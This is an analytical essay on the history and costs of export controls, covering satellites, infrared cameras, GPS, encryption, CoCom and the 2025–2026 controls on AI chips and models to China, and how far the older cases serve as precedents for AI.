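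The exemption for fundamental research helps less than it seems to. According to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016), it covers the results of research but not the tools or the conduct of it. A Danish student can read the published paper about a satellite's measurements, but to help build the instrument, the student may have to see controlled drawings, for which the university needs a licence. In 2002 the State Department let universities send their research satellites to institutions in allied countries without a licence, but it did not extend this to the companies and national laboratories that work on the same missions.

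Several scientists described the effects of the controls at a hearing of the House Committee on Science and Technology, published as *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009). A French graduate student waited 18 months for permission to use Mars data on a NASA computer. An MIT group gave up its part in an international space astronomy mission, and the foreign partners continued without it. Steven Squyres, who led the science on NASA's two Mars rovers, said he had turned away able students and researchers from Denmark and Canada. Some professors left material out of their lectures because they were unsure what they could legally say in front of foreign students.

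These witnesses wanted looser rules, but they were describing their own projects, and the delays are specific enough to believe. They don't show how common such cases were, and the best count of foreign researchers suggests they were not widespread. The National Academies' *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009) reports that the number of foreign scholars in American science and engineering rose 14 per cent, from 70,704 in 2001–02 to 80,654 in 2006–07. In the physical sciences, which include space research, the number fell by 5 per cent. That fits the scientists' complaints, but the fall is small, and tighter visa rules after the attacks of September 2001 could also have caused it.

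The panel also reported that some scientists avoid controlled subjects for fear that they won't be able to publish or to recruit the students they want. This loss is harder to count, because research that nobody starts doesn't appear in records of refused licences. The panel accepted that lost research may be unavoidable for items that must be controlled, such as weapons-grade materials, but it objected to lists that were out of date or too broad.

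The missile regime defines cruise missiles broadly. It sorts unmanned aircraft by range and payload, so a surveillance drone that flies far enough with a heavy enough load counts as a cruise missile. Most of the objections came from allied armed forces and small manufacturers, but the rule would also apply to a university that wanted a large drone for, say, mapping ice abroad.

Ocean research has faced a series of small obstacles. Scripps Institution of Oceanography, part of the University of California, has needed licences for night-vision goggles and precise military timing devices on its research ships. In September 2025 the State Department added certain large underwater drones to the Munitions List, including those that oceanographers use. It created a licence exemption for legitimate scientific and commercial work at the same time, according to Baker Botts' *New U.S. Export Controls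 on Large UUVs* (2025). The department seems to have learned from its satellite controls, under which universities waited three years for an exemption.

The speed and height limits on GPS receivers have hindered research balloons much less than their reputation suggests. A balloon may climb to 36 kilometres but seldom moves faster than 50 metres per second, which is too slow to trigger the rule. Problems arise when makers apply the rule too strictly. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits* describes a Trimble model that stops reporting above 18 kilometres, whatever its speed, and keeps restarting until it comes down. In *GPS at 60,000 feet* (2013), McGaw, an engineer on a NASA balloon project, wrote that his team's ordinary commercial Trimble units worked at 120,000 feet (about 37 kilometres). A team could avoid the problem by checking the datasheet, but otherwise it could lose track of its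 balloon for most of a flight.

The deemed export rule affected companies' own laboratories. According to the National Academies, Alcatel's researchers in Shanghai could work on fourth-generation mobile networks with colleagues in Germany but not with those in New Jersey. Many of Boeing's engineers on the 787 airliner had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber, and they would not guarantee that their knowledge of composite materials came from elsewhere. To show that the knowledge was civilian, lawyers went through documents from the 1970s, and in some cases engineers invented new tests to prove well-known facts again.

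### Infrared cameras

Infrared cameras detect heat, so soldiers use them to find people and vehicles at night. Firefighters, electricians looking for hot wiring and makers of car safety systems use them too. Military and civilian versions differ mainly in how many detector elements the sensor has, which determines how far away it can make something out, and how many pictures it takes per second. A target crossing the view at 250 metres per second moves 28 metres between pictures at 9 pictures per second and about 4 metres at 60, so it is much easier to track at the higher rate.

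In 2016 BIS and the State Department rewrote their infrared rules together. Companies objected to several parts of BIS's draft, including a proposal to end an arrangement that let American companies sell simpler cameras without a licence to allied countries for use in civil products. The arrangement covered cameras with up to 111,000 elements (the size of a 384 by 288 sensor). BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2016) reports one company's objection that the change would put Americans behind European and Japanese competitors and require licences for sales to Mexico. BIS agreed and kept the arrangement.

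Another company asked BIS to exempt cameras with up to 328,000 elements (640 by 512) and 60 frames per second from the controls, since 640 by 512 had become the industry's standard size, but BIS refused.

The dispute over the slowest cameras is the most instructive, because the two sides disagreed about a fact. BIS wanted to require a licence for cameras that take 9 pictures a second when the seller knew they were going to a foreign military user or into foreign military equipment. Companies replied that no other country treated such cameras as dual-use, that shops sold them cheaply to consumers, and that they knew of none in military equipment. BIS answered that the government knew of foreign military products that used them and were advertised as doing so. Both sides may have been telling the truth about what they knew, since companies can see their own sales and their competitors' catalogues,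 while the government can see intelligence reports.

The State Department's first draft used technical limits, but the 120 comments it received persuaded it that civilian products already exceeded them. In its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016), the department acknowledged that it could not yet write technical criteria to distinguish military systems from commercial ones. For seven groups of products, it relied instead on whom the product was designed for. A product was left off the control list if the company had documents from the time showing that it was designed for civilian as well as military users. Without those documents, a product that had a military user was on the list unless the department ruled otherwise. The department conceded that this test would cover some products that began as civilian. When one commenter raised concerns about scientific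 instruments that universities build for themselves, the department confirmed that making a custom instrument for a civilian user did not bring it under the test.

Controls of this kind also give buyers a reason to avoid American parts. After the United States moved satellites to its arms list, the French company Alcatel Space announced in 2002 that it would build satellites without any parts subject to the American arms rules (ITAR), and it launched the first in 2005. Other companies followed and advertised their products as "ITAR-free". In 2004 European agencies began a programme to make 18 controlled components in Europe, and then added 54 more. Foreign governments can use an American control list to decide which components are worth making, much as designers can use the limits on AI chips to decide how much performance to remove. BIS said it made the 2016 changes partly to stop foreign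 companies from designing out American parts.

### How much industry lost

A 2007 Defense Department study, summarised in the House hearing, gives actual figures for satellites. The last column of the table divides American revenue by the American share.

| Years | US share of world satellite manufacturing | US revenue per year | Implied world market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–98 | 63 per cent | $6.6 billion | $10.5 billion |
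| 1999–2001 | 52 per cent | $5.5 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 2002–06 | 42 per cent | $4.2 billion | $10.0 billion |

American companies' share of the market fell from 63 to 42 per cent while its size hardly changed, so they lost sales to foreign companies. If they had kept 63 per cent, they would have earned about $2.1 billion a year more in the last period. Critics of the controls often quote the fall as though licensing had caused all of it.

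Companies surveyed for the same study reported losing $2.35 billion in sales to licensing over four years, or $588 million a year. Even if all of those sales had been satellites, the annual loss would explain only about 28 per cent of the $2.1 billion. The reported losses may be too high, since two companies could both have counted the same lost contract. They may also be too low, because they leave out sales that companies never tried for, and half of those surveyed had not applied for export licences because of real or expected trouble with the process. European makers were also improving in these years with their governments' support, and they might have taken much of the American share under any rules.

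The American space industry lost sales worth about 1 per cent of its revenue to licensing. It also spent $49 million a year, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of revenue, on the lawyers, forms and guards needed to comply. These amounts are small for the industry as a whole, but the study found the burden heavier on smaller suppliers, and for a parts maker with 50 employees it may decide whether to export at all. Some of the requirements were absurd. Robert Bigelow, whose company tested inflatable space modules, complained that the plain aluminium stand under his spacecraft counted as arms, so two security officers had to guard it day and night at the launch base in Russia.

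A fair estimate of what the controls cost industry would compare sales of a controlled product with sales of a similar uncontrolled one in the same years and markets, so that recessions and foreign progress affected both. It would also need profit rather than revenue, since a factory that loses one order can often replace it. Before-and-after figures for satellites are nearly useless for this purpose. The government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce list in 2014, and the American share should then have recovered if the arms rules had caused its decline. But a few years later SpaceX began building its own satellites by the thousand, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the rule change.

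### Costs of the AI chip controls

Nvidia's losses from the H20 are the best-documented of any in this history, because the company had to report them in its accounts. When Washington began requiring licences for the chip in April 2025, Nvidia warned investors that it might have to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and orders it could not cancel. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, since the company found other uses for some of the materials. AMD took a charge of about $800 million over a similar chip. Nvidia's estimate was about a fifth too high, even though it covered the company's own inventory and orders and was made only a few weeks ahead.

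Lost sales are less certain. Nvidia said that it could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next one. Its total revenue still rose from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion in that next quarter, with no H20 sales to China. On Nvidia's forecast, the control cost it about 15 per cent of what it would otherwise have sold that quarter, a far heavier share than the space companies reported. Jensen Huang's larger claim, that the controls had closed a $50 billion Chinese market to American companies, was a forecast of what China might buy, so nobody can check it against accounts.

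Lost sales are also becoming harder to attribute to one government's policy. IDC's count implies that Nvidia sold about 530,000 fewer AI chips in China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but by then Beijing was also discouraging purchases. An estimate of what American controls cost should exclude the sales that Beijing stopped, though Huang would answer that Beijing might never have tried to stop them if the supply had continued.

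Chinese university groups are a harder case, because the rules make no exception for them. A licence for an H100 is as hard for a medical imaging laboratory to get as for a chatbot company. The laboratory can still buy Nvidia's slowed-down gaming card, but that has 24 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each fits on one H100 but needs at least three gaming cards, which have no fast direct links between them. Renting H100s abroad is easier. Sixty-four of them cost about $92,000 for a month at about $2 per chip-hour, and 64 chips are far below the 760 or so at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply. The controls therefore make most academic work more expensive and difficult rather than impossible. Reuters reported in 2024 that some Chinese universities and research institutes had bought restricted chips anyway, through local resellers.

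Foreign researchers in the United States have so far lost less to controls on AI chips than they did to controls on satellites. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university can run programs on a cluster of H100s, because using a chip does not reveal how to make one. The deemed export rule applies if the student joins a company and sees its chip designs. The exception was the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which shut the company's foreign employees out of its models for two weeks. A similar licence condition applied to all the leading laboratories for a year would harm research much more than the satellite rules did, because so many of their researchers are foreign.

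The November 2026 rule was little more than two weeks old in early December, so any total for the contracts it has delayed is a guess, but a rough calculation gives the scale of the halt in shipments to South-east Asia. A Malaysian operator with a hall ready for 10,000 H100s would expect to earn about $14 million a month at $2 per chip-hour. Each month without chips costs it that income, less the electricity it doesn't use, whether its customers were Chinese or Malaysian. Nvidia loses much less, because it can sell the same chips elsewhere while they are scarce. American cloud companies may gain, because the rule lets them keep buying chips for the region and some of the lost Malaysian contracts will probably go to them. The total cost therefore depends on whether it covers only American industry, which leaves out the Malaysian operator's loss, or the whole world, which offsets that loss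 against the American gain.

### The reply that the costs were worth it

Supporters of controls can cite most of the figures above. One per cent of revenue is a modest price for keeping satellite technology out of Chinese rockets, since a rocket that reaches orbit reliably can also carry a warhead reliably. The danger was real. Two American satellite makers settled charges that they had illegally passed such technology to China, Loral for $20 million in 2002 and Hughes for $32 million in 2003. Nobody has put a dollar value on preventing such transfers, but it would not have to be very large to exceed $588 million a year.

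For chips the reply goes further, because the H20 control was meant to stop Nvidia from selling the chip to China. A lost airliner sale would have been a side effect, since Washington did not object to China having 737s. Someone who thinks Chinese laboratories should have less computing power will count the lost $8 billion as evidence that the rule worked, and will ask only whether the laboratories got the computing power another way.

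This reply defends controls in general, but most of the complaints were about particular ones. Nobody has since identified anything that was lost by dropping the rule on airliners or the guards on Bigelow's stand. Scowcroft's panel wanted to keep strict limits on nuclear weapons technology, dangerous pathogens and stealth, and to make officials justify every other purely American control again each year, but Congress did not take up the proposal. The Potomac Institute's *An Analysis of the Impacts of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* found that many of the old problems remained after seven years of reform, and recommended ending the arms regulations in their present form. That goes well beyond what the evidence on costs supports, since the largest loss measured in the satellite study was about 1% of the industry's sales.

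## How well the comparison with AI holds

Export controls on gyroscopes, GPS, encryption and computers had very different results, so we can't draw a single prediction for AI from their history. The table compares these four technologies with AI chips and AI models on features that plausibly determined how well the controls worked.

| | Suppliers | Cost of copying | Combining weaker units | Visibility | Need for continuing supply | Agreement among allies |
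|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors | Companies in at least 14 countries | High; takes years of factory experience | Poor: 100 units cut the error only tenfold | Very low | None after purchase | Broad, through Wassenaar and the MTCR |
| GPS signal | One at first, now four worldwide systems | Billions of dollars and decades | One correction station removed the added error | Satellites obvious, receivers not | Constant | Limited; Europe built its own system |
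| Encryption | Hundreds of products | Almost nothing | Easy: encrypt several times | None | None | Common limits in 1998, which Washington largely waived in 2000 |
| 1990s computers | US and Japan for the fastest, many countries for the rest | High for the fastest machines | Good on problems that divide well | Large machines visible, clusters much less so | Moderate; buyers wanted faster models every few years | Strong between the US and Japan |
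| AI chips | One dominant designer, one maker of the most precise printing machines | Very high; Huawei's chips are about four years behind | Good, but needs more power and networking | Low for one chip, high for a large data centre | High; chips age quickly | Japan and the Netherlands control machines; Washington relies on its own rules for chips |
| AI models | A few leading companies; anyone can download open-weight models | Training is expensive, copying the file nearly free | Partial: a weaker model can make more attempts | None for a file; the company sees use of a hosted model | None for a file, constant for a hosted model | None; Washington acted alone in June 2026 |

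Encryption was among the hardest technologies to control. Hundreds of suppliers offered it, copying it cost almost nothing, and buyers needed nothing more from anyone once they had it. Open-weight AI models share these features, except that their users also need chips. A hosted model such as Fable 5 is more like the GPS signal, because one owner supplies it continuously and can cut it off. Europe responded to its dependence on GPS by building Galileo, but few governments could build their own alternative for AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading models.

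AI chips resemble 1990s computers in that a buyer can combine weaker ones. But at the rate of improvement Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a stock of chips soon falls behind, so buyers depend on continuing supply, as they do with GPS. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also describes the most advanced chips as hard to stockpile. This is only partly true of their components, since the memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before December 2024 kept Huawei supplied into 2026.

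Four older technologies are too few to show which of the six features matters most. Anyone who already knows that the encryption controls collapsed can find several features in the table that would explain it. The comparison is more useful for testing arguments about AI, because most of them assume that AI either resembles the older technologies or differs from them on one of these features.

### Did controls mostly hurt American companies?

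James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that export controls since the 1980s have mostly hurt American companies and strengthened their foreign competitors, without holding back the countries they targeted. He republished the argument in *H200*, during the debate over selling that chip to China, and concluded that the United States should capture the market.

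Lewis's best example is drones. The United States refused to sell them to Turkey, which then developed its own, including the Bayraktar. Lewis reports that Turkish drones are cheaper and quicker to build than American ones, and that many observers think they are better. He also blames American refusals for the drone industries of Israel and China, but Israel was already selling drones to the US Navy in the 1980s, so its industry had other origins.

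Machine tools are a weaker case. Lewis says that Washington tightened controls on them after the Soviet Union used imported machines to make quieter submarine propellers, and that the tighter controls drove American makers out of business. But those makers were already losing to Japanese competitors at home, where export controls don't apply. In 1986, a year before the propeller affair became public, the Reagan administration was negotiating limits on machine-tool imports from Japan and Taiwan to protect American makers.

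Lewis says that foreign companies were displacing American ones in encryption until Washington lifted the restrictions, and that American companies then came to dominate internet software. If so, the harm ended soon after the restrictions did. This is a good reason to drop a bad control quickly, but it isn't evidence of lasting damage.

Lewis's argument holds only if a foreign competitor can make an equivalent product in quantity. Turkish drone makers, European satellite suppliers and Australian programmers could all do that. Huawei makes only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, so for now it can take Nvidia's customers in China but very few elsewhere. Lewis expects the controls to strengthen Chinese chipmaking in the long run, but that depends on whether they have sped it up or slowed it down, which is still unsettled.

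### Selling chips to keep buyers from China

In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to sales of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. David Sacks, the White House adviser behind the policy, argued that if the United States did not supply other countries, they would turn to China. This argument reminded William Reinsch of the 1990s encryption debate.

Reinsch agrees with the policy but thinks Sacks applied it to the wrong countries, because enforcement officials expect goods sold to the two Gulf states to end up in Russia or China. He adds that such decisions are hard because people who want tighter controls argue that a sale "could" harm national security. Their opponents can show that the harm is unlikely but never that it is impossible, so they often lose.

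The comparison with encryption holds only if buyers can get a similar product elsewhere. In 1999, a customer whom Washington refused could get a foreign encryption program that was about as good, so the refusal protected little. In 2026, a Gulf state that Washington refused could not easily have turned to Huawei, which could not make enough chips for its customers in China. A chip resold to China also adds to its scarce supply, whereas another copy of an encryption program added nothing to what was already available. Sacks's argument is stronger for AI models, because any government can download a good Chinese one for free.

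### CoCom's lists, leaks and quarrels

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw three warnings from CoCom: control lists grow, controlled goods leak, and allies quarrel over the controls. They expect all three problems to be worse with China.

Control lists grow partly because military technology is hard to separate from the rest of an economy. In 1976 a Pentagon task force, the Bucy panel, argued that even commercial computers needed controls because their wide use would better prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. That reasoning would justify controlling almost anything useful. Politicians also add items to punish an invasion or to avoid looking weak. A former Biden official described to Lind and Mastanduno fighting every day to keep the list short. The pressure can also come from outside the licensing office. BIS announced that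 the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its November 2026 rule on remote access.

But control lists also shrink. The performance limit on computer exports rose nearly a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002, and in 2026 Washington began licensing the H200 and dropped the control on model weights. Lind and Mastanduno themselves describe how the administration reversed its restriction on the H20 within months, reportedly in exchange for Chinese concessions on minerals. Controls look to have tightened in crises and loosened under commercial pressure rather than grown steadily. Frequent changes may be as hard on allies as a long list, since their companies can't plan around them.

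The allies' worst quarrel came in 1982, over a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law, the Reagan administration barred European companies from supplying the project with equipment that used American technology. European governments told their companies to ignore the order, and Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". Reagan lifted the sanctions that November, about five months after extending them to foreign companies, and CoCom lasted another 11 years. Allies can therefore quarrel seriously over one control and still cooperate on others.

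American allies had stronger reasons to cooperate during the Cold War. Bown (2023) points out in *The Return of Export Controls* that CoCom's early lists followed American interests because its members depended on American aid. By the 1980s they had strong manufacturers of their own and wanted shorter lists. The Soviet bloc also accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding minerals. CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, but Washington now negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese companies have used the gaps to stockpile chip-making machines.

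Washington has an advantage in controlling the most advanced chips because it needs the cooperation of only a few governments, such as those of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas CoCom eventually had 17 members. But a former official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to restrict their chipmaking machines only "under significant duress". According to Allen and Goldston, these governments generally have the legal power to control advanced chips and equipment, even where they have nothing like the US Entity List. Their willingness to act, and to pay for enforcement, therefore matters at least as much as their laws.

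### Did CoCom work?

The Toshiba affair shows how hard it is to judge whether export controls work. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machines for shaping propellers. Quieter propellers made Soviet submarines harder to track, and American analysts worked out the connection in 1987. CoCom failed to stop the sale, but the Soviet Union went to considerable trouble to get the machines, which suggests that it had struggled to do without them.

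The cost of the failure is also uncertain. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* notes that the sale was worth $17 million and that one estimate put the damage at $30 billion, assuming the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines.

Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked, despite its many leaks. Marks (2023) also credits export controls with a key role in winning the Cold War, and recalls that Russia in 1989 looked like America in the early 1950s. That comparison is poor evidence that the controls worked, because most of what made Soviet life look old-fashioned, such as its shops and housing, had little to do with imported technology. Soviet industry also absorbed foreign technology badly, as Gustafson argued. Merton reports that years after the Soviet Union had bought 4,000 Xerox photocopiers, 85 per cent of its design offices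 were still copying drawings by hand.

American officials could not agree on the size of the effect. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work and so was judging his own programme, estimated that controls had contributed to an electronics lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later used documents from a KGB defector to calculate that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. In 1986, however, the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind and called export controls only "possibly" a factor. The Pentagon and CIA estimates may have measured different things, perhaps the best Soviet chips and ordinary factory output. But officials who disagreed about the size of the gap by a factor of nearly two had little chance of measuring how much of it the controls had caused.

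Soviet spying is ambiguous evidence too. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union held had come through its intelligence services. This shows that CoCom leaked badly, but it also suggests that legal purchases were hard enough to make a large theft programme worthwhile.

Merton thinks the strongest indirect evidence for the controls is how hard Soviet officials lobbied against them. The lobbying shows that they wanted the goods, though perhaps only to save money. China's position in 2026 is confusing by the same test. After Washington licensed H200s, Chinese customs officials said the chips were "not permitted" to enter the country, according to CSIS. China may no longer have needed the chips, or it may have wanted to protect Huawei even if that did some harm to its AI companies.

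### Is chipmaking different?

Defenders of the chip controls accept much of this history but argue that chips are easier to control than earlier technologies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large AI projects are detectable because they use thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so suppliers can keep them from a buyer, which is hard to do with data or algorithms. Officials can measure computing power. Finally, a few companies dominate the main steps of chip production.

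There is strong evidence that the supply of chip-making equipment is concentrated. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond chips*, the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 per cent of the value added in the industry, and five companies lead the market. Lind and Mastanduno reply that the United States and its allies also held most advanced technology during the Cold War. The difference is one of degree. Toshiba agreed to the propeller-machine sale after learning that French companies were selling similar machines, whereas only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines. A monopolist can't argue that a competitor will make the sale anyway, and officials have only one seller to watch.

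The other three properties are less reliable. Remote rental weakens detection and exclusion, and the H20 showed how much a measure of peak speed can miss. Sastry and colleagues say the limits of their approach include better algorithms and dangerous models that need little computing power.

Defenders also cite evidence that the controls are having an effect. Asia Society's *America's technology siege is working* reports that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than the equivalent at TSMC and yields about a third as many good chips. It counts Chinese companies' use of inferior chips and foreign rentals as direct evidence of success. This is reasonable if the aim is to raise costs. But if smuggling, renting and using inferior chips all count as success, it is hard to say what would count as failure. A test of the policy would need an expected result named in advance, such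 as how far behind Chinese models should be by a given date.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from IAPS, another Washington think tank, estimates how much computing power the controls were keeping out of China. It calculates that selling China 890,000 H200s, the maximum under the January 2026 policy, would raise the country's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over the level projected for 2026. That implies a projected level equivalent to at most about 356,000 H200s. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's output alone in 2026 as equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which have the same peak speed as H200s. By that estimate, the sales would have roughly doubled the year's domestic supply, which is still a large effect but less than half of what IAPS calculated.

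### Judging success without a comparison

Merton quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's 1958 definition of a successful control as one that reduces another country's military strength by enough to outweigh the control's disadvantages, including any loss of strength to the country that imposes it. Nobody can directly observe either the reduction or the disadvantages.

Controls that work attract little attention, whereas Toshiba's propeller machines and Boeing's gyroscopes became famous because something went wrong. As an invented example, if 60 of 100 controls worked and 40 failed, and people wrote about half of the failures but only one in 20 of the successes, they would write about 20 failures and three successes. A reader would conclude that 87 per cent of controls fail, rather than 40 per cent. Lewis's list of cases could have the same bias.

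Lewis acknowledges a few successes, such as controls on the design of parts for military jet engines, which covered know-how as much as finished products. China built its own stealth fighter but relied on Russian engines for its best fighters into the 2010s, which fits his view. But jet engines are also very hard to make, and few companies make good ones, so China might have struggled just as long if Western companies had been free to sell the designs. Advanced chipmaking is also very hard, and controls on it cover know-how too. Jet engines are therefore a better precedent for chip-making machines than for AI chips, which any competent data-centre operator can use.

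The other problem is that no country went through the Cold War, or the years since 2022, without controls. Comparing similar products can partly make up for this. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 American rule that required licences for certain goods with military uses in China. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 before it took effect. They compared Chinese companies that had imported the 59 controlled categories with companies that had imported only the dropped ones, and measured how much more the first group changed after 2007.

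| Measure, for companies that had imported controlled goods | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled goods imported from the US | −89.5 per cent |
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4 per cent |
| Research and development spending | +49.1 per cent |
| Patent applications | +41.3 per cent |
| Related patent applications by their Chinese suppliers | +361 per cent |

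The companies did not fully replace American goods with foreign ones, which weakens the common argument against controls that someone else will always make the sale. But the companies and their suppliers did far more research, as critics of controls predict.

The study measures effort better than results. Patent counts do not show whether a Chinese substitute worked as well as the lost import, and some of the extra research spending probably went to reinventing things that companies used to buy. Officials chose the 18 categories to drop by considering military usefulness first, then the size of American exports and whether other countries sold the product, so the two groups of companies may have differed in ways that statistical adjustments missed. The study also did not measure Chinese military strength, which was the rule's target.

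### What a delay is worth

Much of the debate has shifted from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay it, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026). A chip shortage limits how much computing power China has relative to its rivals, and how long that delays China depends on how fast AI advances.

The earlier calculation of China's lag assumed twelvefold yearly growth. At that rate, Chinese developers with a tenth of their American rivals' computing power would be about 11 months behind. If progress were twice as fast, so that a year's growth took six months, the same shortage would put them five and a half months behind. Faster AI progress can therefore shorten the lag even if the controls are working as well as before.

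The length of a lag in AI can't be compared directly with the length of one from the Cold War. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, a four-year lag in microelectronics was a fourfold gap. At twelvefold growth a year, a seven-month lag in AI is also roughly a fourfold gap. These are measures of different things, but a lag of a few months in AI may matter about as much as one of several years did then.

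For some uses, a country needs only to reach a fixed level of ability. A gyroscope good enough for a missile stays good enough, so after a five-year delay the country has what it needs. An AI model that can find and exploit flaws in today's software is similar. James Sanders of CNAS says in The Cipher Brief's *Export controls backfire* that the most capable models need ever more computing power, but any given level of ability needs less over time. For such uses, controls can therefore only provide time to prepare.

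Faster progress makes that time less useful if people prepare no faster than before. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. They cite a British government test in which the best public model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one from 18 months earlier. At that rate, a model seven months behind the leader would complete about half as many steps. Seven months is enough time to patch many important systems, but two months may not be.

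Other uses depend on having a better model than an opponent. A model that attacks a well-defended network has to beat the defender's model, so a fourfold gap matters for as long as it lasts, whatever level the weaker side has reached. The lead would matter more if the best models speed up the research that produces their successors, because it could then widen. But the controls would then have to keep working year after year, and Lind and Mastanduno expect controls to work best at first, before the target adapts.

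The economic value of a lead is harder to judge. The Internet Governance Project cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that countries gain most by spreading a technology through their economies, not by inventing it first. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks China's factories and government offices can run AI on weaker chips if they have enough of them, so restricting the H200 would delay China only in the short run. But China was short of chips in 2026. If Hsu and Ding are right, limits on how many chips China can buy or make matter more than limits on the speed of each one.
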